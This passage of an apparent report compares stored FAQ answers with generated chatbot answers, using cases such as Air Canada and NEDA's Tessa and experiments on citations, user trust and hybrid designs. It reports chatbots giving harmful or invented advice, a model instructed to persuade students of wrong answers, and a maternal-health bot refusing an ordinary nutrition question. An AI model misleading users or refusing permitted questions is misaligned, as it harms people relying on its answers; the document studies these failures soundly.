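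Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves open whether the chatbot used AI. People still often cite the case as an AI hallucination, and one executive whom Goldman quotes lists it among failures of hallucinating chatbots.

The evidence is limited and inconclusive, but it suggests that the reply was stored text. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies let a language model write to their customers. The reply also had formatted text and a working link, and the airline spoke of updating the chatbot as if someone could edit the answer. If the reply was stored, the false answer in the best-known legal case about a chatbot's false answer was written by someone at the airline or working for it, and was either outdated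 or badly worded.

The tribunal considered whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so under its reasoning the choice between the two kinds of system is almost irrelevant to liability. An organisation can demonstrate such care more easily with an approved list of answers, provided somebody compares the entries with current policy. The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline might have done better if it had submitted the contract terms it relied on.

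### How Tessa changed from scripted to generated replies

Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, and the company Cass operated it. All its replies were originally prewritten. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the work, says the team chose this because AI wasn't ready for people at risk of eating disorders.

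In 2022, Cass upgraded its systems and added what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used a generative model to compose new replies. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's chief executive says that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive says that nobody told the charity about it and that she would not have approved it.

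NEDA seems to have believed it still had a scripted chatbot. Shortly before the failure, its spokesperson told the news site Motherboard that Tessa was not ChatGPT and followed "predetermined pathways", according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The spokesperson also cited a trial with 700 women as evidence that Tessa helped. The researchers had tested a rule-based version, so their results did not show whether a generative model's replies would help.

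In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who once had an eating disorder, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. It suggested "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. She posted about this online, and NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent the organization screenshots.

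Tessa gave ordinary weight-loss advice, which Maxwell accepts might sound harmless to most people. It was dangerous because its readers were seeking help with eating disorders. A tool that checked each sentence against a reliable diet guide could have approved all of them. The clinicians who wrote the original scripts knew their audience and, according to NEDA's chief executive, would never have written such content.

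The scripted replies also had problems. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to choose healthy snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. Cass says this text was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. The text was removed soon after the complaint.

Another user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* takes such replies as evidence that the chatbot was never truly rule-based, because its developers had mentioned a proprietary AI algorithm. A prewritten answer matched to the wrong message would explain the reply just as well. It sounds like praise for a user who has listed their strengths, and the software may have failed to recognise that this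 user had listed the opposite. Tessa's developers knew that scripted conversation was difficult. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes problems they met while refining the chatbot.

Scripting limited Tessa's possible replies to a list that a clinician could read in full, but it did not make Tessa safe. If NEDA's account is right, the upgrade removed that limit without the charity's knowledge. An organisation that buys a stored-answer system should therefore require the supplier to get its written permission before any software composes replies.

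### Noticing, reproducing and correcting the errors

The cases differ in how a person could tell that something was wrong, and in what it took to stop the error.

| Case | What could reveal the error | Did the same question bring the same answer? | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Jamie | The answer itself | Not reported | Switched off the ministry's chatbot |
| Seizure snippet | First-aid knowledge or the linked page | Yes, when The Verge checked | The snippet was gone by late December |
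| Penny challenge | Basic knowledge of electricity | Not reported | Removed the answer within days |
| Alexa and fact checks | The page it named | Yes, for at least one question over several days | Fixed reported answers, but new questions failed |
| MyCity | Knowledge of the law | Often not | Added warnings, changed the model, closed it after two years |
| Cursor | Knowledge of the company's policy | Not reported | Posted a correction within hours |
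| Air Canada | The linked page | Not reported | Promised to update the chatbot |
| Tessa | Knowledge of eating disorders | Not reported | Took it down within a day |

Ask Jamie's errors were the easiest to see, and Cursor's was the hardest. A Cursor customer could not have found the mistake by reading the email carefully, and the nonexistent policy was not on any public page. But stored text can be just as hard to doubt, as Moffatt found. Experiments can test whether people in general notice such errors.

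A less obvious advantage of repeatable errors is that they can be reported sooner. Suppose that 50 people a day ask a particular question, and that one in 100 of those who get a wrong answer reports it. If the stored answer is wrong, all 50 receive it, and the first report should arrive after about two days. If a generator gets the question wrong 5% of the time, it misleads two or three people a day, and the first report should take about 40 days. In both cases, around 100 people have been misled by the time of the first report.

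When a user reports a wrong stored answer, an editor can look up the text, see the error and replace it. If a generator gets a question wrong 5% of the time, someone who retries the question has a 95% chance of getting a good answer and may decide that the user was mistaken. Something similar happened in New York City, where the technology office's August 2025 report recorded no inconsistent responses, although auditors had found some by repeating a question. Repairs to a generator are also harder to check. A tester needs about 59 good answers in a row to be 95% confident that the generator now gets a particular question wrong less than 5% of the time.

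Correcting a mismatch is harder than correcting stored text, because the same weakness in the software can affect questions nobody has reported. Alexa's repeated trouble with fact-checkers shows how long such errors can continue. Stored and generated answers are more alike in this respect than they first appear, and the operator has to test with new questions after every repair.

### Why cases cannot give an error rate

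These stories don't show how often either kind of system fails, because they don't include the total number of answers given. Amazon told Full Fact that Alexa had given the wrong responses "a very small number of times", but didn't publish that number or a total. Ask Jamie had been in development or use since 2014, and the reports of its failure don't include how many questions it had answered correctly. Mismatch rates from controlled tests are a far better guide to how often these systems fail.

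The cases are also a skewed sample. People shared screenshots of the safe-sex advice given to the parent of a sick child because it was funny. If Ask Jamie had instead given that parent the isolation rules for adults, the error could have done more harm, but probably nobody would have posted it. Dull errors, such as quoting last year's fee or the wrong closing time, seldom reach a newspaper, whichever kind of system makes them. Journalists also test a city's chatbot more readily than a small company's, and since 2023 a failure has been more newsworthy if it involves generative AI. The number of well-known cases on each side therefore reflects reporters' interests as much as the systems' reliability.

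Misclassification adds to the problem. Anyone who calls Moffatt's case a hallucination counts it as a failure of generated answers without knowing whether a model generated the answer. Tessa could count as a failure of either kind, depending on which of its replies one considers.

A single case can still disprove the claim that matched answers are never misleading. Operators' logs would be more useful than news stories for measuring how often failures occur. Air Canada could have searched its chatbot's records for the sentence about applying within 90 days and counted the customers who received it. The tribunal's decision includes no such count. If the sentence was stored text, every customer who asked the same question may have received the same false promise.

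## Studies of whether users notice errors and check sources

The earlier worked example assumed that users notice three quarters of mismatches but only one quarter of generated errors. If so, a generator that makes fewer errors than a stored-answer system can still do more harm. The experiments below show what people rely on when they judge an answer and how seldom they check one, but none tests the assumption directly by showing people both kinds of error and counting how many they catch.

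### Whether people notice a wrong answer

The closest evidence comes from experiments on advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with the language model GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

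Students who never learned the correct answers did not come to distrust a model that had repeatedly been wrong. In the fifth conversation, which was about a question the student had felt unsure of, a model that had been wrong in the previous four changed 89% of students' answers, and one that had been right in all four changed 90%. Whether the model was defending a true answer in the fifth conversation made no clear difference. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61% for the model that had been wrong and 95% for the one that had been right.

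Students were better at judging the model's claims when they felt sure of their own answer. If the model disagreed with such an answer in the first conversation, it changed the student's mind 84% of the time when the model was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. So some knowledge of the subject helps people resist false claims, but people who ask an election office about a deadline usually ask because they don't know it.

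Users don't need to know election law to notice an obvious mismatch, such as the reply about turning 18, so they should catch it much more often than a false deadline. Close mismatches are harder to notice, because a bank customer who wants to skip a loan payment and reads about missing one has to know that the difference matters. The assumed rate of three quarters may be about right for obvious mismatches but far too high for close ones.

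A third experiment, with 420 students, ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with it, while others saw only a one-line hint naming that answer without reasons. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

| | After four right answers from the model | After four wrong answers |
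|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, the conversations changed 42% of these answers and the hints changed 17%. Explanations evidently make a false answer more convincing, and a chatbot, unlike fixed text, can defend an invented rule when the user questions it. The percentages won't carry over to a real service, because ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to defend falsehoods and the hint came from "an experimental AI assistant", which has less authority than an election office.

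The results still give a rough way to vary the worked example. Suppose users catch only one in ten generated errors, about the share of unsure students who held out without feedback. The generator with 19 errors then becomes the worse choice once a wrong answer is 33 times as bad as no answer, instead of 44 times. If users also catch only half of the mismatches, the threshold rises to about 71 times. The comparison depends heavily on how many mismatches people notice, which these experiments didn't measure.

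Catching an error doesn't always make people more careful. In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of the last group had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example.

### Citations and trust

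A link to a source gives users a way to check an answer, but it also makes the answer look more reliable. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations came from a web search on the answer. For others, the software picked citations at random from earlier participants' questions, so they were unrelated to the subject.

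Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The effect is small, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings. Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when citations were random, but their regression supports a weaker claim. A citation added 0.39 points, but 0.27 points were lost if it was random, leaving a gain of about 0.13.

Even the loss of 0.27 is hard to attribute to the random citations. Citations appeared as bare numbers until a participant moved the mouse over one to see the web address, and participants did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers. For the rest, a random citation looked the same as a valid one. To produce the gap, the few who looked would have had to rate answers with random citations almost three points lower than answers with valid ones. They gave the answers with random citations 7.55 on average, and a rating almost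 three points higher would exceed the top of the ten-point scale. Chance differences between the groups are a more likely cause, especially as the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives better evidence from a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 people representative of US adults saw summaries from Google's AI Overviews. Adding references significantly raised people's trust in the summaries and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same whether the references were valid, broken or invented.

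The effect was significant for three of the nine questions, those about inflation, jobs lost to AI and oversight of the police. It was not significant for the question most like an FAQ entry, the one about how often adults need vaccines. Each question had fewer ratings than the whole experiment, so a small effect on any one question could have gone undetected.

These results apply to stored answers too. A link to the election office probably makes a mismatched answer more believable, just as it does an invented deadline.

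### How often people open the sources

Few people follow the links under AI summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the summaries a few weeks after the visits. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to those without one.

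That comparison can't show whether the summaries caused the difference, because Google displays them more often for some kinds of question than others. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this with a field experiment in January and February 2026, recruiting 1,065 people in the United States who installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.

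On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had hidden it. With the summary, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared with 54% without it. (The researchers' own article in ProMarket gives slightly larger effects.) These figures count clicks on all unpaid links on the page, so the share of searches in which someone opened a source to check the summary must be lower than 28%, and is probably far lower.

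Someone who wants to know the date of an election may reasonably stop at a summary that gives it without opening the source, and someone who does open the source may want to read more rather than check the answer. But if almost nobody opens the source, a correct link does little to protect users from a false answer. When an editor checks a stored answer against the official page, that one check serves every user who receives the answer.

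People with more reason to check sources do so more often, but they still usually don't. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of one research tool clicked a link in at least 15% of its reports. On another tool, the average click-through rate was 5.5% for reports that a language model rated high quality and 3.8% for those it rated low quality. If users clicked mainly because they doubted what they read, the low-quality reports should have had the higher rate.

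Citation layout also affects how often users check sources. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with a chatbot that showed each of them about 26 citations. They clicked on citation markers 4.03 times on average when they had to click to reveal the content, and between 0.76 and 1.22 times in three other layouts. Even in the layout with the most clicks, they left most of the citations unopened.

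### What people decide with a model's help

A system can also give a correct answer that the user fails to act on. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults in late 2024. Each participant read an invented medical case, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, then named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

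The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

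Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The models' success rate fell from 95% to about 69% in conversations with people, partly because people left out details the models needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that gave only part of the necessary information. The rate then fell by half because people didn't include the models' correct suggestions in their final answers.

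The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models are now old, and newer ones may well ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a case, not ill themselves. But the trial suggests that even if experts find 96.7% of a chatbot's answers free of errors, the share of users who come away with the right idea could be much lower.

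Stored answers don't avoid this problem. MomConnect's software, for example, returns several suggestions and leaves the user to choose. In the trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose barely better than chance. Recognising one's own question in a list is easier than choosing a diagnosis, but a pregnant woman who has to decide which kind of headache she has is doing much the same task as these participants.

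### When a system declines or says too little

So far the harm from no answer, n, has been a single number. It really depends on what the user does next. Let c be the trouble of looking elsewhere and r the probability that the user ends up with a wrong answer from the next source. Then n = c + r·w, and the rule for when to answer becomes

1 − p < r + c/w.

However high the stakes, a system should answer if it is less likely to be wrong than the source the user would otherwise turn to. If that source is wrong 10% of the time, a wrong answer can be at most ten times as bad as no answer. In the worked example, stored answers are better only when a wrong answer is more than 10.6 times as bad as no answer, so the generator with 57 errors would be the better choice at any stakes, as long as users notice none of the errors. People who give up can be counted in r if giving up is as bad for them as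 a wrong answer.

When a chatbot declines to answer, the source users turn to next can also be inaccurate. Canada's auditors found that the tax agency's telephone staff answered only slightly more than half of general benefit and business questions accurately. If those staff were the alternative, a chatbot would have reason to decline only when its own answer was about as likely to be wrong. The agency has since reported 92% accuracy for its staff, which would justify declining far more often.

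In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose AI summaries had disappeared visited more websites, made about as many searches as before and were just as satisfied with Google. This suggests that withholding a generated answer needn't drive people away if good links take its place. The experiment doesn't show whether the websites they visited were right. It also didn't test how people respond to a refusal, since over 95% of them either noticed no change or weren't sure. A voter who reads "I can't answer that" and sees a phone number is worse off than they were.

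Admitting doubt can also reduce users' trust. Li and Aral coloured the passages of a summary in which the AI supposedly had low confidence, and for some people they also coloured those in which it supposedly had high confidence. Both versions lowered trust in the summary, but marking only the low-confidence passages lowered it more. If people react the same way to a match score shown beside a stored answer, as in the South Carolina chatbot, some will disregard correct answers.

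Very short answers may have a similar effect. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students were no more likely to accept a bare hint when it was true than when it was false. The lack of reasons protected them from false hints but also made true ones easy to dismiss. Some readers could likewise dismiss an FAQ entry that reads only "Yes, within 30 days", particularly if they already believe something else. Adding a sentence that gives the reason for the rule might help.

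### The VIOLETS trial

A trial planned for the US midterm elections of November 2026 deals more closely with election FAQs. It involves *VIOLETS*, a University of Maryland chatbot for voters in Montgomery County, Maryland, that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot searches pages from the state and county election boards, and the language model GPT-4o-mini writes an answer from the seven closest passages. Software removes links that aren't on an approved list and sends a question to a person for review if the passages don't contain enough information.

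The plan randomly assigns residents to three groups. The first uses the chatbot, the second searches official election information, and the third answers questions unrelated to elections. The researchers expect the chatbot to increase trust in election officials, knowledge of voting procedures, and political engagement, and to reduce belief in conspiracy theories about elections.

No results appear to be public yet. The project's page describes the trial as still to come.

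When results appear, comparing the chatbot and search groups should show whether voters learn more from generated answers than from official pages they find themselves. The knowledge scores will matter most, since citations alone can raise trust. The trial can't show whether stored answers are safer, because no group receives them. A fourth group given the election boards' own FAQ answers would have allowed that comparison at little extra cost.

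The team also planned to test the chatbot before releasing it. One test measures how similar its answers are in meaning to the boards' official FAQ answers. This is a weak check on accuracy, because two sentences that differ only in the deadline they give can score as nearly identical. In another test, a language model plays voters and asks the questions. Bean and colleagues similarly used simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did.

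## Systems that combine generation with stored text

A developer can use a language model without having it write everything the user reads. These designs differ in how much of the text the model writes, and therefore in which errors can still occur.

### A language model that only chooses

In the strictest design, suggested earlier, a language model only picks an entry from the stored list. The developer numbers the entries, and the model returns the number of the one that fits, or 0 if none does. Ordinary software checks that the number exists and displays the approved text. South Carolina's election chatbot has 41 answers, so this design would allow only 42 outcomes, and an election official could read them all in advance.

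This rules out invented deadlines. It also limits deliberate misuse, because someone who tricks the model can at worst make it return the wrong approved answer. Mismatches are still possible, and in the test by Rodrigues and Vas, Claude Haiku 4.5 mislabeled about one message in twelve.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) suggests how a capable model can fail at this kind of task. It tested whether language models could detect legal citations that didn't support the statement they were attached to. In the hard cases, the researchers had replaced the cited page with another page of the same court case, which dealt with the same dispute and often the same statute but didn't support the statement. In the basic setting, no model caught more than 61% of these swaps, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5%. The models tended to accept a shared topic as support. A model that does this could easily give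 a bank customer who wants to skip a loan payment the FAQ entry on missed payments.

The operator also loses some repeatability, because a language model may pick entry 12 today and entry 30 tomorrow for the same question, while an embedding model gives the same words the same score every time. Displaying the stored question above the answer is an easy way to help users notice a wrong match. A voter who asked about moving house and sees "Can I register to vote if I turned 18 last month?" will know at once that the answer is for a different question.

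### Quoting word for word

A short list of approved answers leaves many questions unanswered. A system can answer more of them by quoting official documents, but a language model that copies a passage may change it. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a way to prevent this that he and his colleagues developed at Invetech, a medical device design company.

The software cuts the documents into pieces about a paragraph long and gives each piece a unique reference. After the usual search, the model receives the best pieces with their references and writes an answer that includes quotations, each marked with its reference. The software then replaces the words inside the quotation marks with the original paragraph, which it looks up in the database by its reference. If the reference doesn't exist, the software rejects the quotation. Users see the quotations in a blue box and the model's own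 sentences on a white background.

Yeung compared this method with an ordinary RAG system on 60 cases from a private dataset. Answers with hallucinations outside the blue box fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven answers to one. The share with relevant quotations or data rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of one answer. No quotation contained invented words, which the design guarantees, but about five of the 60 answers still quoted something irrelevant. The software developer Willison (2024) called the method a useful improvement when it appeared but warned that the model may pick misleading quotes.

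The sentences on the white background are still generated. For the voter who moved, the blue box might show the genuine paragraph about the 30-day deadline, with a generated sentence beneath it telling late voters they can register at the polling place. Yeung reports that users intuitively grasp the difference between the two backgrounds but gives no figures, and the citation experiments described earlier are a reason to doubt it.

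A stricter version leaves out the generated commentary. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) apply a system called VerbatimRAG to more than 114,000 research papers on language technology in *ACL-Verbatim*. The system finds passages in the usual way, then a small model marks the words in each passage that bear on the question, and the user sees only those words. They call the result "hallucination-free", which is true in the sense that the system cannot invent wording.

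Choosing the relevant words in a passage is hard, however. Recski and colleagues marked the relevant text in the passages of 100 query-passage pairs, then tested several models on them. Their best model found 45% of the relevant words, and about 65% of the words it selected were relevant. The best general language model found 54% of the relevant words, but only 45% of the words it selected were relevant.

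Of the 100 passages, 53 contained nothing relevant. One version of the language model Mistral returned nothing for only 35 passages, so it quoted from at least 18 irrelevant ones. For example, one query asked how many training examples remained after researchers had reduced a dataset on hate speech. A retrieved passage gave statistics about such a dataset but didn't mention a reduction, and four of the models quoted from it anyway. The small model returned nothing for 60 passages, so it missed at least seven that it should have quoted.

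These numbers come from 20 artificial queries about technical papers, and even the researchers found it hard to decide what was relevant. Relevance should be much easier to judge for an official page on voter registration. But a system that quotes stored text can still choose the wrong page, or the wrong passage on the right page.

Software can also let the model write freely and quote a passage only when the answer looks wrong. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, checked whether each short generated answer appeared anywhere in the 100 passages the model had received. On two standard question sets, 6.2% and 11.2% of the answers did not. One model answered a question about the number of Cracker Barrel restaurants with 639, a figure from its training data, although a newer passage it had received gave 645. When an answer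 did not appear in the passages, the software replaced it with the words from them that the model had given the most weight while writing.

With the best model, these replacements slightly raised accuracy on both question sets. Deleting the unsupported answers instead of replacing them lowered accuracy on the second set from 80.0% to 76.6%, so some of them had been right. The check works for a name or a number but not for a full sentence in the model's own words, which would almost never appear in the source.

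### Exact quotations that mislead

A genuine quotation may not support the statement beside it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which covers answers to clinical questions, therefore uses two separate checks. Software confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the cited source, and a language model judges whether the quotations alone fully support the claim. The software check is reliable because it only compares text, but the models in the legal citation test often got judgments about support wrong.

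Even comparing text needs some care. *GRACE* (2026), a collection of questions about Canadian law, describes a model that often joined separate excerpts from a statute, typically the opening words of a provision and the one subparagraph that applied. Lawyers routinely quote this way, so the researchers accepted a quotation if every fragment appeared in the act. But that rule would also accept a quotation that omitted an "unless" from the middle.

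In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) measured how often exact extracts go wrong. They had people check 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, produced by 16 systems that only copied sentences or parts of sentences. One article reported that more than 200 climbers had died trying to climb Mount Everest, and that an Indian army team planned to remove rubbish from the mountain. A summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", which wrongly implied that the climbers had died removing rubbish.

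At least one problem appeared in 30.3% of the summaries, but most of the problems were less serious than that one. In 15.4% of the summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had nothing to refer to, and 10.7% had a broken connection, such as an opening "But" with nothing before it. These faults confuse readers more often than they deceive them. Words that pointed to the wrong thing appeared in 3.9% and false connections like the one about Everest in 1.1%, so at most 5% of the summaries contradicted or went beyond the article in these ways. Another 4.9% misled readers by what they selected.

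The systems are old and the task was summarising news, so the rates won't carry over to an FAQ. The more useful finding is that the simplest system, which copied the first three sentences of each article, caused the fewest problems. Passages copied whole keep the connections between their sentences, which supports Yeung's decision to quote whole sections.

### Restoring the missing context

Another remedy is to restore the context the extract has lost. *Decontextualization* (2021) defines the task as rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense alone and keeps its original meaning. Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023), in *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, add that readers must be able to see the changes, for instance in square brackets. An election chatbot might display, "The deadline is 30 days before the election [for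 voters who have moved]."

In their method, a language model first asks what a reader would need to know, then looks for the answers in the document, and finally rewrites the extract. Extracts from scientific papers are harder to repair than Wikipedia sentences. Earlier researchers had found that 80% to 90% of Wikipedia sentences needed only the surrounding paragraph and the titles, but Newman and colleagues found that this was true of 20% of scientific extracts. Five experienced researchers took an average of about a minute and a half to repair a Wikipedia sentence by hand, and five minutes to repair a scientific one.

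The models of 2023 did badly. The best method scored 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the words a model adds match those a person added. The measure is harsh, since people also disagree about what to add, and current models would surely do better. But the words in brackets are generated, so a model could put the wrong group of voters in the middle of an official sentence.

An editor can do this work once, when writing an FAQ entry and with time to check it, but some don't do it. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, publishes 47 questions and answers about HIV. One question is whether two people living with HIV can safely have unprotected sex if they have it only with each other. The answer is that "the advice given in question 11 should be followed", with one exception. This works on a web page with numbered questions, but a chatbot that returns the entry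 unchanged leaves the user without the advice in question 11.

### Drafts that fall back to stored answers

A system can also decide from the risk of each question whether to let the model answer. In SafeGenChat, a language model drafts a reply and a set of rules decides whether the user sees it. Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *SafeGenChat*, built an HIV chatbot this way, with the UNAIDS list as its stored answers. It follows these steps:

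1. Llama 3 8B, a small language model, drafts an answer. Its prompt includes the two stored questions most similar to the user's, with their answers.
2. If the question's risk score is above 0.8, the system drops the draft and turns to the stored answers.
3. It also uses only stored answers until it has handled at least 15 questions that way, so that it has a record with which to compare drafts.
4. It then combines the model's confidence, the quality of the model's earlier drafts and the risk of the question and draft together. If the combined score is too low, it turns to the stored answers.
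5. If the system has a reference answer, the draft must have a cosine similarity with it above 0.6. If it has none, the system accepts the draft.

The risk score comes from a list of keywords. For example, "medication" makes a message high-risk, and "die" puts it in the top category. If the list lacked the word "pills", the question "Can I stop my pills now that I feel well?" would look routine.

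The confidence score is the average of log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) over the words of the draft, where p is the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote. Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues chose this score for its simplicity and cite evidence that it is poorly calibrated for answering questions. A fluent sentence that gives the wrong dose can score well because each word in it is likely.

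The last step has the largest gap. A new question has no reference answer, so the system relies on how well the model did on earlier questions, even though the model is most likely to be wrong on new ones. When a reference exists, a similarity of 0.6 is a low threshold, since two sentences with opposite advice can easily exceed it. The system also treats whatever the stored-answer component returned as correct, so if that component picked the wrong entry, the comparison may reject a good draft.

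Better risk detection may be hard to get. The researchers ran Granite Guardian, an IBM model that detects harmful content, on the UNAIDS list, and it flagged three of the 47 question-and-answer pairs as harmful, including the one that refers to question 11. A filter that blocks official health advice would reduce coverage without making anyone safer.

The paper describes preliminary work and doesn't test the complete system's accuracy. In the Lighthouse evaluation, a version of the system scored lower than the stored answers alone on questions that the stored-answer component had been trained to recognise.

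### Emergencies in an Indian maternal-health service

A chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India has been evaluated much more fully. Jha, Jain and colleagues built it for a WhatsApp service that gains 1,500 to 3,000 users a month and works in English, Hindi and Assamese (*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, 2026).

The software first checks for signs of the user's stage, such as a week of pregnancy or a newborn's age. A triage step then compares the message with lists of danger signs for that stage. During pregnancy, a severe headache with changes in vision is classed as a crisis because it can signal dangerously high blood pressure. After the birth, the same symptoms are classed as a reason for same-day care. If the message matches a danger sign, the user gets a template written by experts. Otherwise, the system searches medical guidelines and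 GPT-4 Turbo writes an answer from them. The model can still tell the user to seek care if it detects a danger that the triage step missed.

To test the triage, medical partners described 150 imaginary patients and decided how urgent each case was. The researchers turned the descriptions into messages like those that women send. The published rates imply these counts:

| Correct response | Messages | System escalated | System did not |
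|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate emergency care | 45 | 43 | 2 |
| Same-day care | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Ordinary answer | 60 | 9 | 51 |

The system caught 78 of the 90 emergencies. That count includes cases where the model raised the alarm after the triage step had let the message through, so nothing later in the system would have caught the other 12. The system missed two of the 45 immediate emergencies, but the sample is small and the true miss rate could be as high as about 15%. Still, these counts are far more informative than the single accuracy figure that Reach publishes for MomConnect's urgency check.

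The researchers also ran the system on 781 questions women had sent to the service. It used a template for 17, and experts judged 15 of those choices correct. All four emergency referrals were right. The system refused 13 messages as outside its subject, but one was an ordinary question about nutrition and another was a vague description of pain that might have been a crisis.

Jha and colleagues report no false negatives for emergency referrals, but their data can't establish that there were none. The experts reviewed the routing only for the 17 messages that received a template, so an emergency among the other 764 would not have been counted.

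A language model also graded the answers to all 781 questions, on a scale where 1 is best and 3 is worst. Adding triage to the RAG system improved the average correctness score from 1.57 to 1.39. Using templates for 17 messages can account for at most about 0.04 of that 0.18 improvement, so unless the graded version used templates more often, something else must have changed, perhaps the instructions to the model.

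An early version of the grader agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because it marked down "I don't know" and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in the usual benchmarks.

Medical experts reviewed 59 generated answers, some from versions without retrieval, and found serious correctness errors in two. One treated slow fetal growth as possibly normal without stressing that a doctor should check it. The other reassured a woman by assuming a stage of pregnancy she hadn't mentioned. The experts found no serious safety problems, but with only 59 answers, the true rate of such problems could be as high as 6%.

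The templates existed only in English, so a woman who described heavy bleeding in Assamese could receive the most carefully written message in the system and be unable to read it. The researchers recommend a version for each language.

Their partners have since begun a pilot. *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot*, by Xu, Jha and Gottron, describes plans to randomly assign users to the old scripted service or the new one. This would be a rare direct trial of the two approaches, but the planned measures are engagement and self-reported health behaviour. Neither would show whether the answers were right, so medical experts would also need to grade a sample of answers from each group.

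### Stored answers for common questions

The simplest combination gives stored answers to common questions and uses RAG for the rest. AISafety.info, a website about the risks of advanced AI, keeps a library of answers that people wrote and edited. A separate chatbot generates replies from a collection of writing on the subject and cites its sources. This suits readers who respond to an explanation with objections the editors didn't foresee, and a weak reply to an objection does less immediate harm than a wrong voting deadline. Because the chatbot is separate from the articles, readers can also tell whether an answer was written by people or generated.

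Aydin and colleagues state a similar rule for Lighthouse, which is to prefer an expert's answer if it matches the question and otherwise look for evidence in the archive. But in the hybrid they tested, SafeGenChat drafts first, so a low-risk question may get a generated answer even when an approved one exists.

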